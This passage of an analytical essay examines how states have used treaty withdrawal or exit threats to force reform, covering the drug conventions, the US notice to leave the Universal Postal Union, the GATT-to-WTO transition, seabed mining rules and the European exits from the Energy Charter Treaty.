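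Some governments also have reason to fear retaliation. In his 2003 article, Bewley-Taylor expected the United States to condemn a state that left, and possibly impose sanctions, though he thought richer countries could resist this more easily. The United States has a yearly procedure for applying such pressure. The president lists the main countries that produce illegal drugs or serve as transit routes, and can designate any of them as having "failed demonstrably" to meet their obligations under international drug agreements. A designated country loses most American aid unless the president grants a waiver.

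In September 2025, President Donald Trump gave this designation to Afghanistan, Bolivia, Colombia, Myanmar and Venezuela. Colombia had not received it since 1997. Trump waived the aid cuts for Colombia but announced the following month that he would end American payments to the country.

These decisions do not show that Washington punishes states for leaving a drug treaty. Colombia had not left, and the complaint against it was mainly about coca and cocaine. Bolivia first received the designation in 2008, almost three years before it withdrew. The 2025 list of major drug countries included none of the seven that had legalised cannabis. The procedure is a more serious threat to Latin American producer countries, whose support a broad coalition would probably want.

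The European Union responded more directly to Bolivia's exit. In March 2012, the European Commission began investigating whether the withdrawal justified suspending Bolivia's special trade preferences. Room and MacKay used this case to argue that several states should leave together, because outside governments would find it harder to punish them all. A larger group might well be safer, but each government would have to trust the others not to drop out under pressure.

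That trust would be difficult to build because reformers want different things. Some want to protect traditional plant use, some want to sell cannabis, and others mainly want to reduce the harm from injecting drugs. In 2009, 26 states, including Bolivia, signed a joint statement supporting harm reduction. Bewley-Taylor estimates that about three times as many states ran needle and syringe programmes at home. Bolivia had hoped its signature would win support for its position on coca, but ten European signatories later objected to its amendment. He suggests that they cared more about good relations with the United States.

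Governments also come to want reform at different times. A new government can reverse its country's drug policy during negotiations, while other countries are still waiting for elections or court rulings. The United Kingdom moved cannabis back into a stricter legal category in 2008, four years after relaxing its controls. According to Bewley-Taylor, Latin American leaders who called for a debate on legal markets also thought that large consumer countries, particularly the United States, should act first.

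### What states obtained by staying

Members of the drug control system have won some changes by voting. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs needs only a simple majority to move a drug between the 1961 schedules, although reformers have often lost these votes. In 2007, the Commission rejected a recommendation to place THC under lighter controls in the 1971 convention, a change that requires a two-thirds majority.

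On 2 December 2020, the Commission voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the Single Convention, which lists drugs that the convention treats as especially dangerous and of little medical value. The Commission thus recognised that cannabis has medical uses, but the drug stayed in Schedule I, so the ban on non-medical sale remained.

Bewley-Taylor points out that even if cannabis were removed completely from the schedules, the convention's separate controls on cultivation would still apply, as with coca, unless the parties amended the text.

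In March 2025, the Commission agreed to a wider review of the system by an independent panel of experts, who will recommend ways of improving how states carry out the drug treaties. The proposal, led by Colombia, passed by 30 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions, and the United States, Russia and Argentina voted against it. The panel's recommendations are due before the Commission's next major review of international drug policy, in 2029, and governments will be free to ignore them. If the panel recommended amending the Single Convention, one objection could again stop the amendment from taking effect automatically.

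## The Universal Postal Union: one large state gives notice and gets new rates

In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international mail. It used the threat of leaving to seek new terms, much as Bewley-Taylor had proposed for the drug treaties. The other members agreed to new terms eleven months later, and the United States stayed. It gave notice alone, without a coalition, but many other members wanted a similar change.

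### What one postal service pays another

When a seller in China posts a packet to a buyer in the United States, China Post collects the postage, but the United States Postal Service (USPS) delivers the packet. China Post therefore pays USPS a fee, called terminal dues, at a rate that members set through the UPU. According to the UPU's *One world, one postal network* (2019), members delivered each other's letters free of charge until 1969, assuming that roughly as much mail went each way. They introduced terminal dues once some countries were receiving much more than they sent.

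Postal services in poorer countries generally paid lower rates. Packets of up to two kilograms counted as letters, so these rates also applied to goods ordered online.

In an example from the International Housewares Association, a trade group that lobbied for change, mailing a one-pound package within the United States cost $6.30, while a Chinese company paid $1.40 to mail one there from China. On a $10 product, postage would add 63% to the American seller's price and 14% to the Chinese seller's. USPS lost money only if delivering the package from China cost more than China Post paid it. The $4.90 difference in postage doesn't measure any such loss, because $6.30 is a retail price and not the cost of delivery. If China Post paid $1.40 and delivery cost $2, for example, USPS would lose 60 cents.

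GAO's *International Mail* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts USPS's losses on incoming international mail at $66 million in fiscal year 2012 and $135 million in 2016, mainly because of small packages from China. Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who led the American negotiators, later claimed that the system cost USPS about $500 million a year.

The Postal Service's inspector general reported that, like USPS, American online retailers objected because they faced cheaper Chinese competitors, and private carriers objected because they could not use terminal dues (USPS OIG 2015). But the low rates also helped American consumers and some American businesses, according to GAO.

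### From memorandum to notice

President Trump set out the American demands on 23 August 2018 in a memorandum, *Modernizing the Monetary Reimbursement Model for the Delivery of Goods* (Federal Register, 2018). He wanted terminal dues to cover USPS's costs as fully as domestic postage did, without favouring foreign senders over American ones or postal services over private carriers. If a UPU congress in Ethiopia the following month did not agree, the United States would "consider taking any appropriate actions". He did not mention withdrawal in the memorandum, and affirmed that the country intended to keep participating fully in the UPU.

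The congress in Ethiopia agreed only on a plan to present a new payment system to the next regular congress, in 2020. On 17 October 2018, the UPU received the American notice of withdrawal. The White House (2018) announced that the United States would set its own rates no later than 1 January 2020. The United States would negotiate during the notice period and was prepared to rescind the notice if the negotiations succeeded.

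Under Article 12 of the UPU's constitution, withdrawal takes effect one year after the UPU receives the notice, so the members had until 17 October 2019 to reach an agreement. If they failed, the United States would leave unless it cancelled its notice, whereas before the notice the existing rates would have continued. As a result, countries that benefited from those rates and had been content to wait now needed an agreement too.

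The United States lost little at first by giving notice, because it remained a full member for another year and could still propose changes and vote on them. But the deadline also put pressure on Washington, which would have had to leave or publicly back down if there was no deal.

### The year of negotiation

Eight days after the notice arrived, the UPU's Council of Administration agreed to fast-track a review, according to the UPU's *5 things to know about "Option V"* (2019). Experts met in February 2019, and in April the Council chose three options for members to consider. By 7 June enough members had voted to hold an Extraordinary Congress, only the third in the UPU's history.

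All three options concerned small packets and bulky letters. Option A kept the existing system but brought rate increases forward from 2021 to 2020. Option B let countries set their own "self-declared" rates from 2020, up to a ceiling based on their domestic postage. Option C combined faster increases with self-declared rates phased in between 2021 and 2025.

The Congress opened in Geneva on 24 September, 23 days before the American withdrawal was due. Its rules required members to begin with the option furthest from the status quo, which was Option B, the one the United States preferred. In a secret ballot, 78 members voted against it and 57 in favour, with nine abstentions. CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) reported that support was higher than delegates had expected, partly because South Africa had proposed an amendment to protect smaller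 postal services from steep increases. Navarro had already called Option C "acceptable", so the defeat did not end the negotiations.

Matano Ndaro, a Kenyan official who helped lead the talks, believed that adopting Option C could have driven out many supporters of Option A, and that the United States would probably have left as well. Delegates negotiated through the night, and the Congress postponed the next day's session from the morning until 3 p.m. They then presented a compromise called Option V, for "victory". More than sixty countries spoke in favour and none opposed it, so the Congress adopted it by acclamation on 25 September.

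Option V had four main terms:

- From 1 July 2020, a country that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter mail a year could set its own rates for small packets and bulky letters. Countries sending it mail could do the same in return.
- From 1 January 2021, all members could introduce self-declared rates, with a five-year phase-in for other large importers.
- Ceilings based on domestic postage, and limits on yearly increases, would prevent very high charges.
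- Countries that sent very little mail, typically the least developed, could pay less than the self-declared rates.

The tonnage threshold used 2018 data (UPU, 2019), and the United States was above it. The American letter revoking the withdrawal was dated 10 October, according to the UPU's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019). The UPU's director general, Bishar Hussein, displayed it at the White House on 15 October, two days before the deadline.

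### Why the threat worked

The Trump administration also withdrew from UNESCO and from a nuclear missile treaty with Russia, but neither withdrawal led to new terms. The threat to leave the Universal Postal Union had several advantages that those withdrawals lacked.

The postal dispute was about the price of delivering one class of mail. Negotiators can compromise on a price by changing the starting date, adding a ceiling or charging some countries less, and Option V did all three. Parties to the drug conventions have no similar middle point between banning cannabis sales and allowing them.

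The other members also had much to lose. Hussein warned that an American exit would mean "a total destruction of the service" because their postal services could no longer exchange mail with USPS. He had a strong reason to exaggerate, since he was trying to hold the UPU together. The White House planned to negotiate separate agreements, and USPS already had some with other postal services. But replacing arrangements with more than 190 countries in a year would have been hard. Ndaro also expected private competitors to take business from postal services if the UPU broke up.

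The other members could not keep cheap delivery to American addresses by refusing to compromise, because outside the UPU the United States could have demanded whatever rates it liked. Option V would also make delivery more expensive, but it would limit the increases and protect the smallest senders. This is close to what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, because the United States could take away the old terms whether or not the others agreed to new ones.

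The United States' offer to stay gave the other members a reason to compromise. If they had expected it to leave anyway, they would have gained nothing by agreeing to higher rates. The United States also made a deal easier by accepting less than its first choice.

Finally, some other members had made the same complaint about terminal dues, and all of them could charge more for incoming mail under the new system. Even China, which had opposed Option B, supported the compromise. A senior Chinese postal official expected his country to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues, but also to receive more.

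### Would the rates have changed anyway?

The UPU had begun reforming its rates before the notice. Its 2016 congress in Istanbul created a separate class of rates for small packets and approved increases from January 2018. Before that meeting, Linn's Stamp News reported that China was due to move out of the "developing country" category, which would raise its payments.

These changes helped end USPS's overall loss on incoming international mail. GAO reports that USPS covered its costs for this mail in fiscal year 2018, which ended seventeen days before the UPU received the American notice, though it may still have lost money on some packets from China. Members had also agreed to consider a new system in 2020, and the 57 votes for Option B show that self-declared rates had support well beyond the United States.

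Those votes are hard to interpret, though, because some members may have wanted self-declared rates anyway, while others may have voted for them only to keep the United States in the UPU. Even with an American exit three weeks away, Option B lost by 21 votes. Without that pressure, members might well have chosen something closer to Option A, which would not have let the United States set its own rates.

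The notice almost certainly sped up the reform. The UPU normally spends a four-year cycle on such reforms, and this one took less than a year. The congress planned for 2020 did not meet until 2021, and the rates agreed in Istanbul had taken more than a year to come into force. On a similar schedule, new rates would probably not have applied before 2022, at least eighteen months later than under Option V. So the threat seems to have hastened and strengthened a reform that many members already wanted. The case is weaker evidence that one state can force a change that nearly all the others oppose.

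### What it cost the United States

Other countries could also set their own rates for American mail, and some did so in 2020. An association of international mailers told GAO that several countries had used the reform to charge more, and that USPS passed the increases on to its customers. One American company stopped mailing goods abroad because a $20 product could cost the buyer more than $60 with postage.

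USPS's international mail fell from about 1 billion pieces in fiscal year 2017 to about 355 million in 2022. Revenue fell from about $2.7 billion to $1.7 billion, and costs from about $2 billion to $1.3 billion. The surplus therefore shrank from roughly $700 million to $400 million. USPS officials said revenue would have fallen further without the new rates.

Incoming mail volume fell 74% over five fiscal years and outgoing volume fell 38%, according to Supply Chain Dive's summary of a 2023 report by the USPS inspector general. The self-declared rates were only part of the cause. USPS officials considered them the main reason for the drop in incoming mail, but pandemic travel restrictions had begun only a few months before the rates took effect, and new customs rules also made mailing goods harder. Outgoing small packages declined even to countries that had not introduced self-declared rates.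 The inspector general also blamed competition and new ways of shipping goods.

Some of the trade took another route. Foreign sellers could send goods to the United States as cargo and have a logistics company hand them to USPS as domestic mail. Foreign postal services with offices in the United States could also undercut USPS on outgoing mail, because they still paid the lower regular dues to some countries. Within the United States, private carriers such as FedEx and UPS probably gained, as did companies competing with cheap imports. American businesses that mailed goods abroad were worse off.

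### The arrangement since then

The UPU has since extended the approach. It reported that members agreed at its September 2025 congress in Dubai to apply one method, based on each country's own rates, to all countries by 2027, and to gradually use self-declared rates for parcels as well. The UPU kept safeguards for countries that send little mail. The proposals sent to Dubai included a 10% limit on yearly rate increases for small packets, with an exception for mail to or from the United States, according to APPU's *Congress proposals* (2025).

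USPS still sets its own rates for incoming small packets. In April 2026 it proposed new rates that would start on 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *USPS Proposes Changes to Inbound Small Packet Mail Rates* (2026). It also plans to apply self-declared rates to incoming parcels from the same date, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rates for International Parcel Mail Kick In Next Year* (2026).

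By then, American customs policy had disrupted the mail far more suddenly than the new postal rates had. In July 2025 Trump ordered an end to the duty exemption for imports worth less than $800, and the change took effect in late August. The New York Sun's *Global Postal Carriers To Resume Shipments to America Following 80 Percent Plunge* reported the resulting drop in mail to the United States. Belize had to adopt a UPU system for calculating and paying American duties, and added $1 to the price of every package to the United States to cover the cost, according to The San Pedro Sun's *Belize Postal Service Adds $1 Fee on All Packages* (2026).

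The European Union followed with a duty of three euros per item in July 2026. The UPU reported that both measures immediately affected e-commerce mail, according to ABC Color's *La red postal mundial pierde ingresos, afectada por las tensiones comerciales* (2026). The 2019 compromise had limited what the United States could charge other postal services for delivery, but it did not protect them from new import duties. The United States could impose those without a UPU vote or another notice of withdrawal.

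## From GATT to the World Trade Organization: replacing the treaty others relied on

The United States went further over trade than it had in the postal dispute, when it threatened to leave a treaty and then stayed on better terms. In 1991 it agreed with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, that both would leave GATT, the main treaty on world trade, and sign a new one. Other states could join the new treaty only if they accepted obligations that many of them had previously refused.

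### The 1947 agreement

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began as a stopgap. Governments negotiated it while drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization, but the charter never entered into force. GATT never formally entered into force either. WTO's *Institutions and Procedure* explains that members had applied it provisionally since 1 January 1948. By the end of 1994 it had 128 signatories, according to WTO's *The 128 countries that had signed GATT by 1994*.

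GATT's central rule was most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN). Article I, quoted in Moore's *The Decisions Bridging the GATT 1947 and the WTO Agreement* (1996), required a member that gave an advantage to any country's product to give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the same product from every other member. If the United States cut its tariff on Japanese bicycles from 10% to 5%, it also had to charge 5% on bicycles from India and Peru, even if those countries had offered nothing in return.

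*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) explains why this suited developing countries. The large economies traded tariff cuts with one another and cared little about access to small markets. Most developing countries could therefore keep their own barriers and still benefit from the lower tariffs abroad.

GATT was also easy to leave. Its text required six months' notice, but because members applied it only provisionally, they could leave with sixty days' notice, according to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*. That record lists only four withdrawals: the Republic of China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia, all between 1950 and 1953.

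### Side agreements that members could refuse

In the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, negotiators wrote separate agreements, known as codes, on matters such as subsidies, dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices) and technical standards. Each code bound only the members that signed it, and most developing countries refused to sign several of them. *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* (Goldstein and Sykes, 2025) calls the result a patchwork of obligations.

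A country that refused a code could sometimes claim the code's benefits anyway. The journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan gives an example in *One Year Cohabitation of WTO, GATT 1947* (1994). Under American law, the United States could put extra duties on code members' goods only if the imports had injured American producers. The United States refused to apply this test to India unless India made more commitments than the code required. When it imposed duties on some Indian goods in 1981, India brought a complaint. The United States quickly settled and gave India the code's benefits, because it expected to lose and to have to apply the test to every GATT member.

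Amending GATT to give new benefits only to states that accepted new duties would have meant changing the MFN clause, which required unanimity. The states that benefited from the clause had no reason to agree.

### The "power play"

The next set of talks, the Uruguay Round, opened in September 1986. Ministers declared that they would treat the negotiations and their results as "parts of a single undertaking". The meaning of this phrase changed during the talks, according to *Single Undertaking* (Patel 2003), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. It first described how governments would negotiate, but by the end it meant that every member had to accept every result, a reading that Patel says had almost no consensus behind it.

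The change of meaning would have had little effect without a penalty for refusing. In 1991, American and European negotiators devised a plan to impose one, which Steinberg says they initially called "the power play". The United States and the European Community would withdraw from the 1947 agreement and sign a nearly identical text, GATT 1994, as part of a treaty creating the World Trade Organization (WTO). The new text had its own MFN clause, which protected only states that accepted the whole package. The package included new agreements on services, intellectual property and agriculture, as well as five of the old codes. Two other codes, on civil aircraft and government procurement, stayed optional.

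Under the WTO treaty, GATT 1994 is "legally distinct" from GATT 1947. According to *Transitional Co-existence at GATT?* (Raghavan, 1994), the negotiators chose a separate treaty to get around the unanimity rule. A state that rejected the package could keep the 1947 agreement, but it would lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. This closely fits Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power.

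### How GATT 1947 ended

Governments concluded the talks on 15 December 1993 and opened the WTO treaty for signature in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994. GATT members had two years after the treaty entered into force to join as original members, but it did not settle what would happen to GATT 1947 in the meantime.

In September 1994 the United States told its main partners that it would leave GATT 1947 on the day it joined the WTO. To leave on 1 January 1995, it would have had to give notice by 2 November. Raghavan (1994) explained that neither treaty would apply between a state that belonged only to the WTO and one that belonged only to GATT 1947, except for rights and duties that already existed.

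American officials worried about free riders, states that would put off joining the WTO but use the old MFN clause to claim its new benefits. Other governments thought this problem was small, since late joiners would have to meet their obligations retroactively. They were more concerned about countries that wanted to join but could not ratify in time. Switzerland, the WTO's future host, expected to need a few extra months because it had to hold a referendum. Some participants also suspected that Washington wanted to escape trade complaints pending against it. An American diplomat was quoted as saying that the complaints would "go up in smoke".

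The United States gave way on the date in return for protection against free riders. On 8 December 1994, GATT's members decided that the two treaties would coexist for one year after the WTO began work on 1 January 1995, with one possible extension of up to twelve months. During that time, WTO members did not have to give the new benefits to GATT members that had not yet joined, and they could follow WTO rules even where these conflicted with the old agreement. *WTO's Startoff Date Officially Set* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that about fifty participants had ratified or passed the necessary laws by the time of the decision, and that GATT's director general expected about a hundred to be ready by the start date. The members do not seem to have used the extension, since UNCTAD's *GATT-94* gives 1995 as the last year in which GATT 1947 applied.

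The joint exit planned in 1991 turned out to be unnecessary. The members ended the old treaty together, so any state that might have preferred to stay in it no longer could.

### What a developing country had to compare

An example with invented numbers shows why a state might accept a package it disliked. Suppose GATT 1947 gives a developing country guaranteed access to foreign markets worth 100 a year, 60 of it from the United States and the European Community and 40 from everyone else. The new package would add 10 through better access but take away 40 through new obligations, such as stronger patent protection.

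| Outcome | Guaranteed access | Cost of new duties | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old agreement stays intact | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The country accepts the new package | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| Neither: the country refuses, and the two large markets leave GATT 1947 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The country would prefer to keep the old agreement. But once the two large markets are leaving, it can only choose between 70 and 40, so it joins and ends up 30 worse off than before. It would join at any cost below 70.

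A country that sold less to the two large markets would be harder to pressure. If they accounted for only 20 of its 100, turning down the same package would leave it with 80, so it would refuse. But it could refuse only while the other members also stayed in GATT 1947. Each member that moved to the WTO would reduce the value of staying behind, which would fall to zero once the treaty ended.

The third row is probably too pessimistic, because a state with no guarantee may still trade on good terms. China was outside GATT at the time, yet it exported to the United States at MFN tariff rates. Washington renewed those rates each year, and China had no assurance that it would do so again. The second row is more open to dispute, since some countries may have gained much more than 10 from the package.

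### Was it coercion?

The case for coercion comes mainly from Steinberg. His *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that GATT members opened trade rounds by bargaining under formal rules that gave every state an equal say, but closed them by bargaining based on power, in which states with large markets had more influence. He called decision-making by consensus "organized hypocrisy" because it let powerful states get their way while appearing to treat all members as equals.

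His later figures help explain why this coalition needed two members. In GATT's early years, the United States produced about 65% of the members' combined economic output, and it largely designed the agreement itself. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40%, while the Community's had passed 20%. By then, they could impose terms only by acting together. The United States and the Community's twelve member states were about a tenth of GATT's signatories, so their critical mass came from the size of their markets.

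Nearly every member joined the WTO, but this is little evidence of whether they were coerced, because a state would sign whether it gained from the package or feared exclusion. Stronger evidence of coercion is that most developing countries had turned down several of these agreements when they were free to do so. This is still not conclusive, because they had refused the codes one at a time, and the WTO package combined them with things they wanted.

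Textiles were one of these. Since 1974 the Multi-Fibre Arrangement had allowed rich countries to limit clothing and fabric imports from poorer ones. The WTO package required the rich countries to remove these quotas by 2005. The concession was real but slow, since importing countries could wait until the final day to free about half of the trade. During the transition they could also impose new limits when a damaging rise in imports was only imminent. Moore notes that GATT's ordinary rule required the rise to have happened already.

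The package brought farm trade under much firmer rules. Governments had to replace most import quotas with tariffs and then lower those tariffs, and rich countries had to reduce their export subsidies. Many of the new tariffs started so high that exporters gained little access at first.

The new system for settling disputes was probably the clearest gain for developing countries. Under GATT, a government accused of breaking the rules could stop a panel from hearing the case or block its ruling. In the WTO, a case went ahead unless every member, including the complainant, agreed to stop it. Members filed about 12 complaints a year under GATT (535 in 46 years) and about 34 a year in the WTO's first eight years (269 in total). Brazil and India, among others, brought cases against the United States and the Community, but poorer members complained that they lacked the money and lawyers to use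 the system fully.

Some officials from developing countries thought a single package would help their countries. Julio Lacarte Muro, a Uruguayan ambassador who chaired one of the negotiating groups, argued that it would let them offset losses in one area with gains in another. The head of the UN's trade and development agency, however, warned that one side could end up with 90% of the benefits and the other with 10%.

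The package therefore seems to have been both a bargain and coercion. In the example above, a large clothing exporter might value the new access at 50 instead of 10, which would raise the package's net value to 110 and make it better than the old agreement. A country that exported few textiles and imported most of its medicines would have had less to gain. But neither country could keep the old terms, so the exit threat worked the same way on both.

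### The cost to the states that forced the change

The United States and the Community changed what members owed one another but kept GATT's practice of making decisions by consensus. One determined member could therefore block any revision to the WTO treaty, which was about seven times as long as GATT. According to Goldstein and Sykes, even members that want to negotiate an agreement only among themselves now need everyone's permission.

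Steinberg traces part of the deadlock to the power play. Developing countries that had been made to open their markets began to demand more in return. They also learned to stay united by linking many issues in a common position, which made it harder for a large state to win over one member with a single concession. In the Doha Round, which began in 2001, they could not impose their terms, but they repeatedly blocked American and European proposals.

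The United States and the European Union then made the same threat harder to repeat by signing many smaller trade agreements with their own MFN clauses. If they left the WTO today, their partners in those agreements would keep their guaranteed access, so many states would have much less reason to follow them into a new treaty.

The United States also came to resent the court system it had championed. Its officials had expected the WTO's Appellate Body to enforce rules that mostly favoured American interests. Instead, it ruled against American anti-dumping methods, emergency tariffs and duties on goods from Chinese state-owned companies. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear cases.

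Goldstein and Sykes wrote in September 2025 that the United States had "effectively withdrawn" from the WTO without doing so formally. It had broken its tariff commitments and disregarded the MFN principle. Its conduct still did not match its legal position in January 2026, when President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies but not from the WTO.

Goldstein and Sykes argue that GATT lasted because governments could bend its rules when domestic politics required it, whereas the WTO's stricter rules forced them to either obey or defy. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because GATT never had to absorb a state-directed economy as large as China's. China joined the WTO in 2001, and its exports put many American manufacturing workers out of work. Goldstein and Sykes themselves give China much of the blame for the WTO's troubles, so a looser treaty might have come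 under severe strain too.

### Seabed mining: winning new terms by staying out

Another group of industrial states won a change to a treaty in 1994, this time without having joined it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had created an international authority to control mining on the deep ocean floor. Under Part XI, mining companies could be required to share their technology, production would be limited, and governments would help fund the authority's own mining enterprise. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign, and other industrial states signed but did not ratify. Several passed their own seabed mining laws, and in 1984 eight of them agreed not to issue licences for overlapping areas.

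By November 1993, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later, almost all of them from developing countries. Most of the countries that could pay for the International Seabed Authority or do the mining had not joined. On 28 July 1994, the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that removed the compulsory sharing of technology, the production limits and the duty to fund the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Officially, the agreement only "implemented" Part XI, the Convention's section on seabed mining, but it prevailed wherever the two conflicted, and any state that ratified the Convention later had to accept both.

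The industrial states had less to take away here than in the trade case, because the Convention's supporters did not yet depend on seabed mining. But they could withhold money, technology and near-universal membership. The concessions also cost developing countries fairly little. Commercial mining had turned out to be much further off than negotiators had expected in the 1970s, so the revenue those countries were giving up was distant and uncertain.

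Germany joined the Convention in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and the United Kingdom in 1997. Other governments had rewritten the Convention's mining system partly to bring the United States in. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, outside that system.

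## The Energy Charter Treaty: a coordinated European exit that delayed reform

The industrial states won new seabed rules by staying out of a treaty until other governments changed it. Several European governments, by contrast, began leaving the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2022, while a reform the European Union had pushed for was waiting for a vote. Their dispute over whether to leave or reform the treaty delayed the vote for two years, and the parties then adopted much the same reform.

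### What the treaty protects

Governments signed the treaty in 1994, mainly to protect Western European companies that invested in energy in Eastern Europe. Each party promises foreign energy investors fair and equitable treatment and protection against unlawful expropriation. Under Article 26, an investor who believes a state has broken these promises can take that state to international arbitration.

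Mondaq's *LSG Building Solutions v. Romania* describes a typical case. Between 2010 and 2013, ten investors put money into five solar plants in Romania, which at the time supported renewable power with tradable green certificates. Romania later changed the scheme several times, and a tribunal found that the country had denied the investors fair and equitable treatment.

Investors had brought 162 cases under the treaty by December 2023, according to Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026). The most controversial concern fossil fuels. ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary is suing the Netherlands over the Groningen gas field. The oil company Klesch wants at least €175 million from the EU, Germany and Denmark over a 2022 windfall tax, according to the campaign network CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). Yet investors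 in renewable energy have brought roughly 60% of the claims, the lawyer Johannes Tropper writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The ECT’s Long Road to Modernisation* (2024).

A party can leave the treaty with one year's notice, but the sunset clause in Article 47(3) requires it to keep protecting existing investments for 20 years after its exit takes effect. Investments made after that date are not protected. Power plants and pipelines take decades to pay for themselves, and without such a clause a government could give notice, wait a year and then change the rules for investors who had relied on the treaty.

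Italy gave notice on 31 December 2014 and left the treaty on 1 January 2016, but the sunset clause requires it to protect older investments until 2036. It now faces a claim from the Luxembourg steelmaker ArcelorMittal over an investment of 2 billion euros. ArcelorMittal can win only if the clause covers that investment.

The clause also makes withdrawal a weaker threat. For 20 years, a state that leaves gets little relief from claims over investments made before it left, and the remaining parties lose little because their companies keep the protection those investments already had.

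### How the reform stalled

Talks on modernising the treaty began in November 2017, driven mainly by the EU. On 24 June 2022 the parties reached an agreement in principle. It would replace the open-ended duty of fair and equitable treatment with a list of forbidden conduct, such as arbitrariness and targeted discrimination. Non-discriminatory measures to protect health or the environment would not count as indirect expropriation unless they were manifestly excessive. EU investors would no longer be able to use the treaty to sue other EU members. The EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland also chose to phase out protection for fossil fuel investments in their own territory.

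The Energy Charter Conference, the parties' decision-making body, was due to vote on the new text on 22 November 2022. But France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, thought it still conflicted with the Paris Agreement. France gave notice of withdrawal on 7 December, Germany on 19 December and Poland on 28 December, according to *The Energy Charter Treaty*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

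Because of the treaty's voting rules, this disagreement blocked the reform. Under Article 36, amendments needed the unanimous support of the parties present and voting. The EU was a party in its own right and could cast as many votes as it had member states in the treaty. This gave it a majority of all votes, though a single vote against would have been enough to defeat an amendment. The EU's governments decided together in the Council of the EU how to use those votes and could not find a majority for the reform. The EU therefore kept asking the other parties to postpone the vote.

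The Council had no majority for leaving either, because some governments wanted to keep the treaty in its new form. So the EU neither approved the reform nor let the other members adopt it.

The EU members that left the treaty kept some influence over its reform even after their notice periods ended. France lost its place in the Energy Charter Conference in December 2023, but through its seat in the Council of the EU it could still help decide what the EU did in the Conference.

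The European Commission had argued against withdrawals and wanted to save the reform. By February 2023 it favoured a coordinated exit instead, Euronews (2023) reported. Belgium, which held the Council's rotating presidency in early 2024, then brokered a compromise. The EU and Euratom, its nuclear energy body, would leave without using their votes. Member states still in the treaty would cast their own votes, and they promised not to block the reform. The Council adopted this plan on 30 May 2024, and the EU gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June.

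The Conference adopted the reform on 3 December 2024. The EU could still have stopped the vote, because its exit did not take effect until 28 June 2025, but its governments had agreed to let the vote go ahead.

The reform enters into force only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and then only among those that have ratified. An earlier amendment, adopted in 1998, took about eleven years to reach that threshold, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT*. To avoid another long wait, the Conference decided that the new text would apply provisionally from 3 September 2025, except in states that opted out.

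Of the forty remaining parties listed in Steptoe (2025), a law firm's guide to the changes, ten declined to apply the reform provisionally: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania and Switzerland. Romania did the same on 16 September, saying that provisional application would conflict with its national law. Several of these states had voted for the reform nine months earlier, according to IISD's *Several States Not Provisionally applying ECT Reform*.

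### One power plant, three paths

The reform did not change the 20-year sunset clause. It removed fossil fuels from the list of investments the treaty covers, immediately for new investments in the EU and after ten years for existing ones.

Suppose a Turkish company has owned a gas-fired power plant in Germany since 2015. Germany's choice determines how long the company can bring claims over the plant.

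According to Tropper, new fossil fuel investments would have lost protection from 15 August 2023 if the Conference had adopted the reform in November 2022 and Germany had stayed. If the ten years of protection for older investments had started the same day, the plant would have lost protection in August 2033.

Germany instead left under the old text on 20 December 2023. The sunset clause protects the plant for 20 years, until December 2043.

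Germany could also have stayed and applied the reform provisionally from 3 September 2025, as Türkiye does. The ten years would then end in September 2035.

The results are different for a second plant that the company built in 2024:

| Path | Plant owned since 2015 | Plant built in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reform adopted in 2022, Germany stays | Protection until August 2033 | No protection |
| Germany leaves under the old text | Protection until December 2043 | No protection |
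| Germany stays, reform applies from 2025 | Protection until September 2035 | Protection until September 2035 |

For the older plant, leaving was the worst of the three options for Germany. It protected the plant for more than ten years longer than a reform in 2022 would have, and about eight years longer than staying until 2025. A tribunal would also judge any claim under the old, broader wording. For the newer plant, leaving was as good for Germany as an early reform and much better than a late one.

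Belgium stayed in the treaty but opted out, so the ten years cannot start until the reform enters into force there. An old gas plant in Belgium currently has no date on which its protection ends.

### Whether leaving first was a mistake

Tropper thinks the governments that left should have adopted the reform first and only then discussed leaving. They said they were worried about claims from fossil fuel companies, yet they remain open to such claims from outside the EU for longer than if they had accepted the reform. He suspects that some hoped the treaty would collapse or that every EU member would leave at once, but neither happened. Sebastian Wuschka reached a similar conclusion about the British exit, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2024 in Review*.

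The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, makes the case for leaving. Schaugg (2024), in *Why the Energy Charter Treaty Modernization Doesn't Deliver for Climate*, argues that even the reformed treaty could obstruct climate policy. The fossil fuel phase-out is optional, so fossil fuel investors could still bring claims against most parties outside Europe. The IISD had also objected in 2022 to keeping the sunset clause, because it would make the reformed treaty just as hard to leave. It preferred withdrawal with a separate agreement to neutralise the clause.

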